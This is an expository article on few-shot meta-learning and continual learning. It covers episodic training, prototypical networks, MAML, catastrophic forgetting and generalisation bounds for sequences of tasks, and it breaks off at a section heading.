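# Continual Learning and Meta-Learning: Few-Shot Learning With and Without a Meta-Training Set

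## What meta-learning and continual learning each assume

In meta-learning, a model trains on many small learning problems so that it can later learn a new one from very little data. In continual learning, data arrive in sequence, and the model has to learn from new data while keeping what it learned before. Both fields call a single learning problem with its own data a *task*, such as telling five species of bird apart. Continual low-shot learning combines the two fields by giving a model an endless sequence of tasks, each with only a few labelled examples, and no other data to learn from.

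Meta-learning methods can learn from a handful of examples, but only after long training on a large, separate collection of earlier tasks, called the meta-training set. A continual low-shot learner must also learn from few examples, but it has no meta-training set. How much this matters depends on how meta-learning methods use the set.

### The data behind a 5-shot result

In an N-way K-shot task, a model must sort images into N classes that were absent from its training, using K labelled examples of each class. A 5-way 5-shot task supplies 25 labelled images. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) reported 63.1% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a standard benchmark of small photographs, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

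A simple learner does poorly with only 25 images. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), who introduced miniImageNet in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, tried matching new images to the labelled ones by raw pixel values, with no earlier training, and got 26.6%. Pixel matching is crude, and they split the dataset differently, so 26.6% is not an upper limit on what a learner can achieve with 25 images. Still, most of the gap between 27% and 63% probably comes from training before the task.

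That training uses a lot of data. miniImageNet holds 100 classes with 600 images each. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 80 of the classes, but later papers mostly use Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle's 2017 split, which has 64 classes for training, 16 for validation (checking progress during training) and 20 for the final test. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) and *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (2020) both use this split. Finn and colleagues also use the 64 training classes, but list 12 classes for validation and 24 for testing.

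Sixty-four classes of 600 images make 38,400 labelled images, which is 1,536 times the 25 that give the task its name. Any five of the 64 classes can form a task, so the number of possible 5-way tasks is

(64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 7,624,512,

before counting the choice of images within each class. Finn and colleagues trained their 5-shot model for 60,000 steps with two tasks per step. That comes to 120,000 tasks, under 2% of the number available. Each task used 25 images to adapt on and 75 to score on, so training drew 12 million images in all, and an average image from the training classes came up about 310 times. The "5" in 5-shot counts only the examples per class in the last task of a very long series.

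### Episodic training

Vinyals and colleagues also introduced the routine by which most of these methods use the set. They started from the principle that "test and train conditions must match": if a model will face small tasks with unfamiliar classes, it should practise on small tasks with changing classes. One round of practice is an episode, and it runs like this:

1. Draw N classes at random from the training classes.
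2. From each class, draw K images for the support set, which is what the model will adapt on. Draw some different images of the same classes for the query set.
3. Adapt the model to the support set.
4. Let the adapted model classify the query images, and compute the loss, a number that grows with its errors.
5. Change the model's underlying weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in the direction that would have made the query loss smaller. Then throw the adapted version away and draw new classes.

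Step 5 changes the weights so that the model, after adapting to some images, labels *other* images better, whereas ordinary training changes them so that the model labels its training images better. Researchers call the adaptation in step 3 the inner loop and the slower change in step 5 the outer loop.

A meta-training set is therefore a dataset of datasets. In *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning*, Larochelle (2018) draws it as a row of small boxes, each with its own training part and test part. A second row of boxes, for the final evaluation, contains only classes that don't appear in the first, so memorising the first row doesn't help. Only what helps with adaptation in general can carry over, and the two best-known methods store that in different places.

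### Prototypical networks

The inner loop of Snell and colleagues' method is an average. A neural network f turns each image into a list of features (1,600 numbers in their miniImageNet experiments), which fixes a point in a space with that many dimensions. The prototype of class k is the mean of the points that belong to its support images Sₖ:

cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ f(x), summed over the images x in Sₖ.

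A query image goes to the class with the nearest prototype. Training requires something smoother than a nearest-neighbour rule, so the method converts distances into probabilities,

p(class k given x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ)),

where d is the squared Euclidean distance. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the true class receives, averaged over the query images. The outer loop then adjusts the weights of f to pull query images towards the prototype of their own class and away from the others.

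After meta-training, f stays fixed. A new 5-way 5-shot task requires only 25 passes through the network and five averages. Snell and colleagues show that with squared Euclidean distance, the result is a linear classifier on the features, with weights 2cₖ and bias −cₖ·cₖ for class k. The support set therefore determines only the last layer. Everything the system can do with shapes, textures or lighting is in f, which is learned entirely from the meta-training set.

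The method reached 68.2% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks and 49.4% with one example per class. Although the tests were 5-way, the 5-shot model was trained on 20-way episodes, each with 100 support and 300 query images, and the one-shot model on 30-way episodes. Snell and colleagues found that 20-way training worked better than 5-way training, and conjecture that harder episodes force the network to make finer distinctions. This training requires images from 20 or 30 classes at once, which matters when data arrive in a stream.

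### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine's model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) still uses gradient descent to learn a task. Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. MAML learns the starting weights from earlier tasks.

Write w for the weights and fᵢ(w) for the expected loss on task i of a network with those weights. Write f̂ᵢ(w) for the same loss measured on a small batch, the support images. One step of the inner loop gives the adapted weights

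wᵢ′ = w − α∇f̂ᵢ(w),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and α is the step size. Over M training tasks, MAML looks for the w that solves

minimise (1/M) Σᵢ fᵢ(w − α∇f̂ᵢ(w)).

This notation comes from *Online Meta-Learning* (Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2019), a later paper that shares two authors with the original. Nobody can observe an expected loss directly, so in practice the outer fᵢ becomes the loss on the query images. Under this formula, the weights w may classify badly on every task, as long as one step (or a few) from w leads to a good classifier for each.

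To improve w, the outer loop has to differentiate through the inner step. By the chain rule the contribution of task i is

(I − α∇²f̂ᵢ(w)) ∇fᵢ(wᵢ′),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇² the matrix of second derivatives. Second derivatives are expensive, and the original MAML experiments included a version that leaves them out. It scored 63.15% on the 5-shot tasks against 63.11% for the full method, and ran the network computation about a third faster. Most of the benefit seems to come from taking the gradient at the adapted weights wᵢ′, after the model has practised on the support set. That still requires a support set and a query set from every training task.

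A toy problem from the same paper shows the role of the earlier tasks. Each task is a few points from a sine curve whose height and horizontal shift vary between tasks. After ten gradient steps on five points from a new curve, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.35. A network first trained in the ordinary way on the pooled points of all the curves had an error of 2.19 after the same ten steps. Pooling fails because the same input has different outputs in different tasks, so the network learns roughly their average. MAML could even complete a curve when all the given points lay in one half of the range, because every earlier task had been a sine curve.

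So meta-learning needs earlier data that are divided into tasks, and the new task has to resemble those tasks. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their model stops working as new tasks move far from those it trained on. Theorists combine both conditions into one assumption, that all tasks are drawn from a single distribution. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey that aims to treat the subject rigorously, still defines the problem this way. It draws every task from one distribution, sets some aside for validation and testing, and by convention gives all of them the same kind of input.

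Meta-learning does not, by definition, strictly require a set of source tasks or a task distribution. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) write in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that researchers "often" assume access to a set of source tasks, and that a task distribution is common in the literature but not necessary. With a single dataset, one can repeatedly split the training data into a part to learn from and a part to check on, and tune the learning procedure against the second part. This is still meta-learning, but when the dataset has only 25 images, it is not an obvious substitute for meta-training on 64 classes of photographs.

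### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

Standard continual learning addresses a different problem, in which the data arrive as a stream whose distribution changes over time (Son, Lee and Kim, 2023, *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*). A simple benchmark splits the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five tasks of two digits each. The network trains on the pairs one after another and is then tested on all ten digits.

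Ordinary gradient descent does badly here. While the network trains on the second pair, the loss includes nothing about the first, yet both tasks depend on the same weights. Each step that improves performance on the new digits can damage performance on the old ones, and accuracy on the earlier tasks falls sharply, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because access to the data is restricted. Le, Wei and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning Continually from Low-shot Data Stream* that a network with the data of all tasks in one training phase could train on everything together.

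Son and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. Replay methods keep a buffer of old examples and reuse them while the network learns the new task. One such method, gradient episodic memory, uses the buffer to compute gradients for the old tasks and alters any update that would raise their losses. Another, generative replay, trains a second network to imitate the old examples instead of storing them.

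Penalty methods leave the old data behind and restrain the weights. In the form that Le and colleagues give, training on a new task minimises

loss on the current task + β Σₖ Ωₖ (wₖ − vₖ)²,

where vₖ is the value that weight k had after the earlier tasks and Ωₖ measures how important that weight was to them. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known example, takes Ωₖ from the Fisher information, which reflects how strongly the network's predictions depend on a weight. The number β sets the exchange rate between old and new. A large β protects earlier tasks and leaves little freedom to learn the present one. This is the usual trade-off between stability, which means keeping what was learned, and plasticity, the ability to go on learning. Le and colleagues complain that finding a good β takes a long manual search, and that one fixed value may not suit a whole stream.

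The remaining family adds capacity. New tasks get parameters of their own, so that learning them need not overwrite the old ones.

All these remedies protect what a network has already learned. None of them supplies the general knowledge about images that the features f or the starting weights w carry in meta-learning, and with five examples per class there may not be much to protect. Researchers often report a forgetting score, the drop in accuracy on a task since the model learned it, which can hide this problem. Son and colleagues point out that a task that starts at zero accuracy cannot drop any further. A model that learns nothing from its small tasks therefore gets a perfect forgetting score. They advise reading the score only together with final accuracy, and this matters more as the tasks get smaller.

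### What counts as a task

In meta-learning, the experimenter makes the tasks by drawing classes from a pool. In continual learning, a task is usually a stretch of time in a data stream, and its boundaries are less obvious than benchmarks suggest. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a stream has no built-in boundaries, so someone has to choose them. For example, the same behaviour can reasonably be described as locomotion, running or extending a leg. Methods that detect boundaries automatically still need a criterion from the experimenter, and different criteria produce different boundaries.

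Korte and colleagues used a small artificial stream to test whether the way a stream is divided into tasks matters. A "student" network learned to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network whose weights drifted along a fixed path. They divided the same path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and held total computation constant. With finer divisions, the student had more error on the parts of the stream that were unlike its final task and less on the parts that were similar to it, even when those had come much earlier. Presenting the tasks in reverse order reversed the pattern. These were two-layer networks with a standard optimiser and no method for reducing forgetting, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a working system. The effect itself seems well established, and Korte and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study by Filat and colleagues in which measured forgetting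 also changed with the split while the stream, model and budget stayed the same.

Part of the effect comes from how forgetting is measured. A forgetting score is calculated from a grid of accuracies with a row and a column for every task, so dividing the data into tasks differently changes the grid even if the model doesn't use task boundaries. This ambiguity affects published results, because studies divide Split-CIFAR-100, a popular benchmark made from 100 classes of small images, into tasks of anywhere from 2 to 50 classes.

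A meta-learning method runs into difficulty before scoring, because steps 1 and 2 of an episode require knowing which examples belong to the same task. Without task boundaries, there is no support set to adapt on and no query set from the same task to score against.

### Why the methods do not carry over

Le and colleagues define continual low-shot learning by three properties: the data distribution changes from task to task, memory and computation are bounded, and each task has between a few and a few dozen training examples. They take the limits on memory and computation to mean that the model cannot go back to old task data. They say this setting differs from meta-learning because the learner has no extra dataset from which to obtain prior knowledge, and because it faces a theoretically unlimited number of tasks rather than two datasets, one for meta-training and one for meta-testing.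 They conclude that existing meta-learning methods do not apply directly and propose their own, MetaCL, which combines a penalty on weight changes with a multi-step update meant to strengthen adaptation.

An unlimited number of tasks is hard only when the model has to accumulate them. A meta-learner also meets many tasks after its training, but it handles each one separately. Snell and colleagues averaged their miniImageNet results over 600 test episodes, each of which started from the same f. Nothing passed from one episode to the next, so their order made no difference, and no later episode tested the model on the classes of an earlier one.

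In their 2019 paper, Finn and colleagues argue that the training procedure of MAML and its relatives does not suit continual learning. These methods complete meta-training before deployment, whereas a continual learner has to improve while it is in use. They also generally assume that tasks come from a fixed distribution, but in a real stream the distribution drifts. Finn and colleagues proposed an online version of MAML, which still samples from the data of all earlier tasks and so has to store that data, which Le and colleagues rule out.

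The two accounts fit together, as miniImageNet illustrates. Its 64 training classes yield over seven million 5-way tasks only because they are all available at once, in any combination and as often as training requires. If the same classes arrive as a stream of separate 5-way 5-shot tasks that the learner cannot revisit, they make only 12 tasks, with four classes left over, and the learner receives 300 labelled images instead of 38,400. It cannot practise distinguishing a class in the third task from one in the ninth, because it never has both at once. Nor can it repeat the third task later to check whether its way of adapting has improved. A stream of small tasks is therefore a much worse source of practice than a meta-training set with the same classes, even before the distribution starts to drift.

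Forgetting is the lesser problem for some meta-learning methods. Vinyals and colleagues note that models which classify by comparison with stored examples can take in new ones without catastrophic forgetting. A prototypical network with a fixed f has the same advantage, because the prototypes of old classes don't change. But f never improves, so if the stream moves to images that f represents badly, adding prototypes will not help. The network then has to change f, which causes forgetting because the old prototypes no longer match the new features.

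### Five settings

Researchers have combined the two fields in several ways, and the names are easy to confuse. Son and colleagues distinguish them by whether the stream replaces the inner or outer loop. In meta-continual learning, it replaces the inner loop. Each practice episode is a whole stream, and the model meta-trains on many streams to get better at learning from one without forgetting. This setting keeps the meta-training set and makes it larger. In online meta-learning, the stream replaces the outer loop. Ordinary small tasks arrive one at a time, and the model should learn them faster as it goes. Son and colleagues use that name only for streams with a stable distribution. They call the shifting case continual meta-learning, in which the score also depends on whether the model retains its ability to learn the older kinds of task. Finn and colleagues (2019) also use "online" for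 shifting streams, and the table below follows that wider use.

Continual low-shot learning also has variants. In *Defining Benchmarks for Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2020), the learner receives several few-shot tasks in sequence and is then evaluated on a validation set drawn from all of them. Le and colleagues' version is stricter because it forbids the use of old examples, but it labels every data point with its task, so the learner doesn't have to find the task boundaries.

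| Setting | Data before the stream | What the learner may store | Task boundaries | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot meta-learning | A meta-training set of many tasks, each with support and query examples. No stream follows, only separate test tasks | The whole meta-training set during meta-training. Nothing passes from one test task to the next | Known | Average accuracy on the query sets of unseen tasks, after adapting to each one alone |
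| Continual learning | None required | Limited: a buffer of old examples, or old weights with their importance values, depending on the method | Known in some versions, hidden in others | Accuracy of the final model on test examples from all tasks |
| Meta-continual learning | A meta-training set of whole streams, each with its own test set | All practice streams during meta-training. Within a stream, examples usually pass once | Known between streams, variable within them | Accuracy at the end of each unseen stream, on that stream's test set |
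| Online meta-learning | None required | Varies. The online version of MAML keeps the data of every earlier task | Known, with one task per round | Loss on each new task, after adapting to it |
| Continual low-shot learning | None | In the strict version no old examples, only weights and their importance values | Known in the strict version, through task labels | Accuracy over all tasks in the stream, including the old ones |

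## Theory: what earlier tasks contribute and when they mislead

### Too few examples for a flexible model

Twenty-five labelled images rule out very few classifiers. Barring coincidences in the data, a linear rule (a weighted sum with a threshold) on the 1,600 features of a prototypical network can split 25 images into any two groups. It can fit labels assigned by coin toss as well as it fits the true ones, so a perfect fit to the support set is no evidence that the rule will work on a new image. Son and colleagues note that high-dimensional problems in general need many examples to determine how output depends on input.

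A textbook theorem puts a number on the difficulty. Suppose that someone fixes a code for describing models before seeing any data, and that the learned model takes L bits in this code. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, give the result in this form: with probability at least 1 − p,

error on new data ≤ error on the training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2m),

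where m is the number of training examples. For 25 examples and 95% confidence, the square root stays below 1 only if L is at most 67 bits. An error rate never exceeds 1, so for any longer model the bound is vacuous, meaning true but empty. Sixty-seven bits hold two ordinary 32-bit numbers, and a neural network has thousands or millions of weights.

The solution is to choose a suitable code. A code that gives some models short descriptions must give others long ones. For bird photographs, a good code would give short descriptions to rules about beaks and plumage, and long ones to rules about the brightness of a single pixel. The code must be fixed before the new task's data arrive, but it may depend on other data. Earlier tasks are useful because they show which kinds of rule have worked. Theorists often call this preference for some models inductive bias, and describe it in terms of short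 codes, a small set of candidate models or a prior probability distribution.

### Baxter's environment of tasks

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved that a learner can get this bias from earlier tasks. His central assumption is that tasks come from an *environment*, a set of possible tasks with a probability distribution over them. For example, the tasks of recognising each handwritten letter form one environment, and undoing small rotations of the image would help with all of them. The learner receives T tasks drawn independently from the environment, with m examples of each.

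The learner also starts with a family of hypothesis spaces, each of them a set of candidate functions, and has to choose one space for the whole environment. The score of a space H is

er(H) = the average, over tasks drawn from the environment, of the lowest error that any function in H achieves.

The learner cannot compute this average directly, so it uses the average training error on its T tasks. Baxter's main theorem gives values of T and m large enough that, with high probability, er(H) exceeds this training error by at most ε for every space H in the family.

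For neural networks, choosing a space means choosing features. A network with W weights computes k features, all tasks share it, and each task adds its own output layer with k + 1 weights. The features are then reliable if

m ≥ (c/ε²) [(k + 1 + W/T) ln(1/ε) + (1/T) ln(1/p)] and

T ≥ (c′/ε²) [W ln(1/ε) + ln(1/p)],

where p is the permitted probability of failure and c and c′ are constants that Baxter leaves unspecified. The term k + 1 is the cost of fitting one task's output layer, which every task has to pay for itself. W/T is the cost of finding the features, divided among the tasks. With k = 50 and W = 100,000, the sum k + W/T is 100,050 for a single task, 1,050 for 100 tasks and 60 for 10,000. Once the features are in place, a new task needs examples only in proportion to k.

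Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower bound for networks with on/off units, so the decline with W/T is not a by-product of the proof. The condition that the number of tasks grow in proportion to W is much less certain, because Baxter could not show that so many are necessary. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, features with several hundred thousand weights were trained on only 400 Japanese characters and worked for some 2,600 new ones.

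In its general form, the theorem also requires at least 64/ε² tasks and at least 64/ε² examples of each. For ε = 0.1, that is 6,400 tasks with 6,400 examples each. Even ε = 1, which makes the guarantee useless, requires 64 examples per task, so the theorem never covers a stream of 5-way 5-shot tasks with 25 images each. These constants reflect the method of proof more than what a learner needs. Also, er(H) is an average over tasks, and Baxter points out that results on some tasks can still be very bad. If the average is 0.05, up to a tenth of all tasks could have an error of 0.5.

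### A worked example

A simple estimation problem shows how much a learner can gain from earlier tasks. In each task, the learner estimates a single unknown number θ from one observation, x = θ + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. Across tasks, θ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 0.1.

A learner with no history can only report x. Its expected squared error is the variance of the noise, which is 1.

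A learner that is given μ can do better by pulling its estimate towards μ:

estimate = μ + b(x − μ), with b between 0 and 1.

This estimate misses θ by b × noise − (1 − b)(θ − μ). The two parts are independent and average to zero, so the expected squared error is

b² × 1 + (1 − b)² × 0.1.

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 0.1/1.1 = 0.091 and an error of 0.0083 + 0.0826 = 0.091. The learner moves only one eleventh of the way from μ to its own observation, which reduces its error to one eleventh of what it was.

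In a stream nobody supplies μ, and the learner has to estimate it from one observation in each of T earlier tasks. Such an observation differs from μ because tasks vary (variance 0.1) and because of noise (variance 1). Its total variance is 1.1, and the average of T observations has variance 1.1/T. If the learner puts this average in place of μ and keeps the same b, any mistake in the average enters the estimate with weight 1 − b. The expected squared error becomes

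0.091 + (1 − b)² × 1.1/T = 0.091 + 0.826 × 1.1/T = 0.091 + 0.909/T.

The error is 1.0 for T = 1, 0.18 for T = 10 and 0.10 for T = 100. One earlier task doesn't help here, because a mean based on one noisy observation is no more reliable than the observation it should correct. This recipe wastes some information, since the new observation is also evidence about μ. Including it in the average replaces T by T + 1, and the error after one earlier task falls to 0.55. Neither recipe helps on the first task, and both need about ten earlier tasks to get within a factor of two of the best possible error.

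Knowing μ helps most when each task has few observations and the tasks are similar. With five observations per task, the error is 0.20 when learning from scratch and 0.067 when μ is known. With 50 observations, knowing μ lowers the error only from 0.020 to 0.017. If the variance between tasks is 10 instead of 0.1, even knowing μ exactly lowers the one-observation error only from 1 to 0.91.

### The slow start in larger models

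Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, used the same kind of shrinkage for linear predictors. For each new task their learner minimises

‖w − v‖² + (C/m) Σ (y − w·x)²,

where w is the weight vector for the new task, v is a vector learned from the earlier tasks, and C sets how much the new data count. They tested it on detecting landmines in 29 regions, on exam scores from 139 schools and on pictures of animals. It beat learning each task alone once there were enough earlier tasks. How many were enough depended on a setting that controlled how far v could move from its starting point, and the cautious value required many.

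When tasks share features instead of a mean, the slow start can be much longer. *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations* (2021) treats tasks that are linear rules on d inputs, all built from the same k features. For the hardest collections of M such tasks, a learner that takes them one after another needs at least on the order of

dk^1.5/ε + kM/ε

examples in total to reach error ε on each. The proof assumes that the learner handles single tasks through a ready-made routine for linear rules. The first term is the price of finding the features and doesn't depend on the length of the stream. Learning every rule separately would take on the order of dM/ε examples. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, sharing only starts to pay after about 32 tasks. By the thousandth task it needs about a twenty-fourth of the data.

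### When the tasks move

In the worked example, suppose that the learner has found μ exactly, and that the tasks then change so that θ has mean μ + δ. If the learner still pulls its estimates towards the old μ, the average of (θ − μ)² is now 0.1 + δ² instead of 0.1. The expected squared error is

b² + (1 − b)²(0.1 + δ²) = 0.091 + 0.826δ².

This passes 1, the error of a learner with no history, when δ is about 1.05. At δ = 2 it is 3.4. A small number of earlier tasks and a shift in the tasks do harm by the same route, since both put the prior mean in the wrong place, and their effects add up:

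| Earlier tasks used | No shift | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 4.31 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 3.41 |
| μ known exactly | 0.09 | 0.92 | 3.40 |

More tasks from the old distribution barely help against a shift, which is also hard to notice in time. The break-even value of 1.05 equals the standard deviation of a single observation, so the learner can't detect a shift of that size from one new task. The average over four new tasks would be two of its own standard deviations from the old mean, but the learner has to complete those four tasks first.

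A more cautious learner would pull its estimate less strongly toward the old μ. If the mean moves by a random amount with variance 1, the best b is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and the expected error is 0.52, compared with 0.92 for the learner that relies on the old μ. If the mean doesn't shift, however, the cautious learner's error is 0.30 instead of 0.09. To choose b well, the learner needs to know how much the mean tends to move, which it can only learn from earlier shifts.

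### Bounds for independent tasks

Pentina and Lampert's 2014 theorem has the same structure as the worked example and covers a much wider class of learners. They describe bias as a prior, a probability distribution over predictors that exists before the task's data. Training on the task turns the prior into a posterior, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. The learner also adjusts the prior from task to task, so there is a second pair of distributions, over possible priors. With high probability,

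expected loss on a new task ≤ average training loss on T tasks + (1/√T + 1/(T√m)) A + (1/√m) B + remainder.

Here A is the divergence between the final and initial distributions over priors, B is the average divergence between a task's posterior and its prior, and the remainder shrinks as T and m grow. With unlimited tasks but few examples of each, the A term vanishes but the B term may not, which corresponds to the 0.091 that remained in the worked example even with μ known. If there are only a few tasks, unlimited examples of each make the B term vanish but leave the learner uncertain about the environment. The gap in the bound goes to zero only when the number of tasks and the number of examples per task both grow.

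The proof assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, that every task has the same kinds of input and output, and that the loss is between 0 and 1. The first assumption is standard, and *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) still makes it.

### Bounds for dependent and changing tasks

*Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) drops the assumption of independent tasks in one theorem and the assumption of a fixed environment in another. In the first theorem, tasks may depend on each other, like predicting the results of several chess games by the same player, but each still comes from the same environment. The bound has the same form, except that 1/√T becomes √(w/T), where w measures how densely the dependencies connect the tasks. If each task depends only on its immediate neighbours in the stream,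 w is 2, and the factor is the same as for half as many independent tasks. If every task depends on every other, w equals T, so the factor stays at 1 however long the stream gets, and the bound does not guarantee any gain from further tasks.

In the second theorem, the environment may change at every step. A single prior for all tasks no longer makes sense, so the learner chooses a *transfer algorithm*, a procedure that solves the current task using examples from that task and the one before it. The theorem bounds this algorithm's expected loss on the next task, including a term for uncertainty about the environment that falls as 1/√(T − 1). It makes the strong assumption that each transfer algorithm has the same expected performance at every point in the stream. Tasks may change, but only in ways that keep each procedure working equally well. In the worked example, a mean that moved by the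 same δ at every step would satisfy this assumption, but one that stayed still for 100 tasks and then jumped would not.

Their demonstration has this kind of regularity. Points in a plane belong to two classes, and both classes rotate by 30 degrees between tasks. Each transfer algorithm rotates the previous task's points by some fixed angle and trains a linear classifier on the old and new points together. With 2 to 11 earlier tasks of ten points each, the average test error was 15.0% without transfer, 14.2% with an angle learned by minimising the bound, and 13.5% with the correct angle. Learning the angle therefore achieved about half of the small gain available. Pentina and Lampert leave open how far the constant-performance condition holds in real streams.

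Other bounds include the size of the mismatch explicitly. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) gives one for a setting where a fraction of the meta-training tasks come from a different environment than the test tasks. A related bound in *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) contains a term for how closely tasks are related, which stays above zero even with unlimited tasks and data. The error in the worked example also stays above zero, because no number of old tasks removes 0.826δ², but an upper bound above zero doesn't prove this in general.

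For tasks that evolve gradually, *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025) gives bounds that worsen as the expected squared change between consecutive tasks grows. These bounds fall to zero as the number of examples per task increases, regardless of the number of tasks. Pentina and Lampert's bounds do not, even though a learner with unlimited data on the current task doesn't need earlier tasks. *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning* (2016), by Alquier, Mai and Pontil, instead bounds regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

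### Forgetting, memory and deep networks

In Baxter's model and in both of Pentina and Lampert's papers, the goal is to minimise the loss on future tasks. Earlier tasks matter only as evidence about later ones, so a learner could lose every old solution and still meet the guarantee. In the worked example, if the learner discards its estimate for an old task and later answers with μ, its expected error rises only from 0.091 to 0.10. With a variance of 10 between tasks, it rises from 0.91 to 10. Forgetting therefore does the most harm when tasks differ widely, which is also when earlier tasks help least with new ones.

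The same theorems do not limit how much the learner can store. Baxter's learner compares hypothesis spaces on all T training sets together, and Pentina and Lampert's criteria also average over every earlier task. In the worked example, a learner needs to store only a running average and a count. A network's features can't be summarized this simply, because changing them affects how well every earlier task can be solved, and checking this requires the old examples.

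Continual learning theory does cover memory and old tasks, but under different restrictions. In *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier bounds that grow in proportion to a distance between the tasks' data distributions, because rescaling the inputs can make these bounds vacuous. They also criticise a bound that gets worse for every task as the number of tasks grows. They avoid both problems by assuming that one true function fits all tasks and that each task's inputs are a fixed transformation of earlier inputs, as when a benchmark rotates the same digits. They then bound the error of learning with a buffer of old examples, and of knowledge distillation, in which the new model learns to reproduce the old model's outputs.

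If the learner weights all tasks equally, their bound for replay is optimal when the buffer holds a constant fraction of each task's data. In an endless stream such a buffer grows without limit, whereas Le and colleagues' strict setting allows no old examples. The assumption of one true function also excludes streams in which the same input needs different outputs in different tasks, as with the sine curves on which Finn and colleagues tested MAML. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) reports bounds for replay that closely follow the measured gap between training and test error in deep networks. These bounds help predict how well a replay method generalises, but they don't measure how much earlier tasks help a learner with no buffer.

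Many bounds for deep networks are too loose to give a usable number. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (2021) noted that earlier theoretical work on meta-learning had not reported numerical values. Zakerinia and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks that learn several tasks together. They describe all the networks with l × k shared numbers and k more for each task. Averaged over T tasks, this is lk/T + k numbers per task, the same form as Baxter's k + W/T. On 30 versions of a digit-recognition task with shuffled pixels, a network with 21,840 weights needed about 32 numbers per task to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training, compared with 400 when it learned each task separately. With shuffled labels instead of pixels, the number fell only from 300 to 167, so the saving depends heavily on what the tasks have in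 common.

Those experiments gave the learner all tasks at once, with 450 to 2,000 examples per task in the image problems. Their bound extends the coding theorem by adding the bits for the shared part and all the task-specific parts, then dividing by the total number of examples. With the 38,400 training images of miniImageNet, the bound would become vacuous at about 110,800 bits, even if the learner made no training errors. With a stream of twelve 5-way 5-shot tasks, which has 300 images in all, the limit would be 861 bits, enough for 26 numbers of 32 bits each to describe the shared features and all twelve classifiers.

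## Guarantees for tasks that arrive in sequence, and their tests

The simplest way to use earlier tasks is to pool their data and train one model on all of it. Pooling already failed on MAML's sine curves, and Finn and colleagues' 2019 paper on online meta-learning adds an example with handwritten digits, where each task has its own background colour. Suppose the first image on a new colour shows a 7. Every image of that colour so far has been a 7, so the pooled data support the conclusion that the next one will be too. A learner that keeps the tasks separate can infer from the earlier tasks, which each had one colour and many digits, that colour is irrelevant.

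### Regret with adaptation inside it

Most of the bounds in the previous section assume that tasks come from a fixed distribution. Online learning theory does without this assumption by bounding regret. In the classical version, the learner picks weights before each round and competes with the best single set of weights in hindsight. That competitor sets a low standard for few-shot tasks, since no single model fits all the sine curves. Finn and colleagues therefore let the learner and its competitor both adapt. Each round has four steps:

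1. The learner chooses starting weights wₜ.
2. At the same time, the environment chooses a task with expected loss fₜ.
3. The learner receives an update procedure for this task, such as MAML's inner step, and computes the adapted weights Uₜ(wₜ) = wₜ − α∇f̂ₜ(wₜ).
4. The learner incurs the loss fₜ(Uₜ(wₜ)), and the next round begins.

The regret after T tasks is

Σₜ fₜ(Uₜ(wₜ)) − min over w of Σₜ fₜ(Uₜ(w)).

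The second sum is the total loss of the best fixed starting point, chosen with knowledge of all T tasks and adapted to each one. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of this starting point as T grows, whatever order the tasks come in.

A classical strategy called "follow the leader" always plays the weights that would have done best in all earlier rounds. Finn and colleagues' version, follow the meta-leader (FTML), plays the starting weights that would have *adapted* best to every task so far:

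wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises f₁(U₁(w)) + … + fₜ(Uₜ(w)).

This is MAML's training problem, solved again after every task with the stream so far as the meta-training set.

Finn and colleagues show that FTML and pooling can choose different weights even in problems as simple as quadratic losses with different curvatures. For two tasks with losses ½w² and 2(w − 1)², pooling minimises the sum, which gives w = 0.8. With a step size of 1/8, the best starting point is w = 0.57. The total loss after one gradient step on each task is then 0.22, compared with 0.27 when starting from 0.8. Gradient descent moves faster on the steeper second loss, so the starting point can be further from that task's solution.

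### The logarithmic bound

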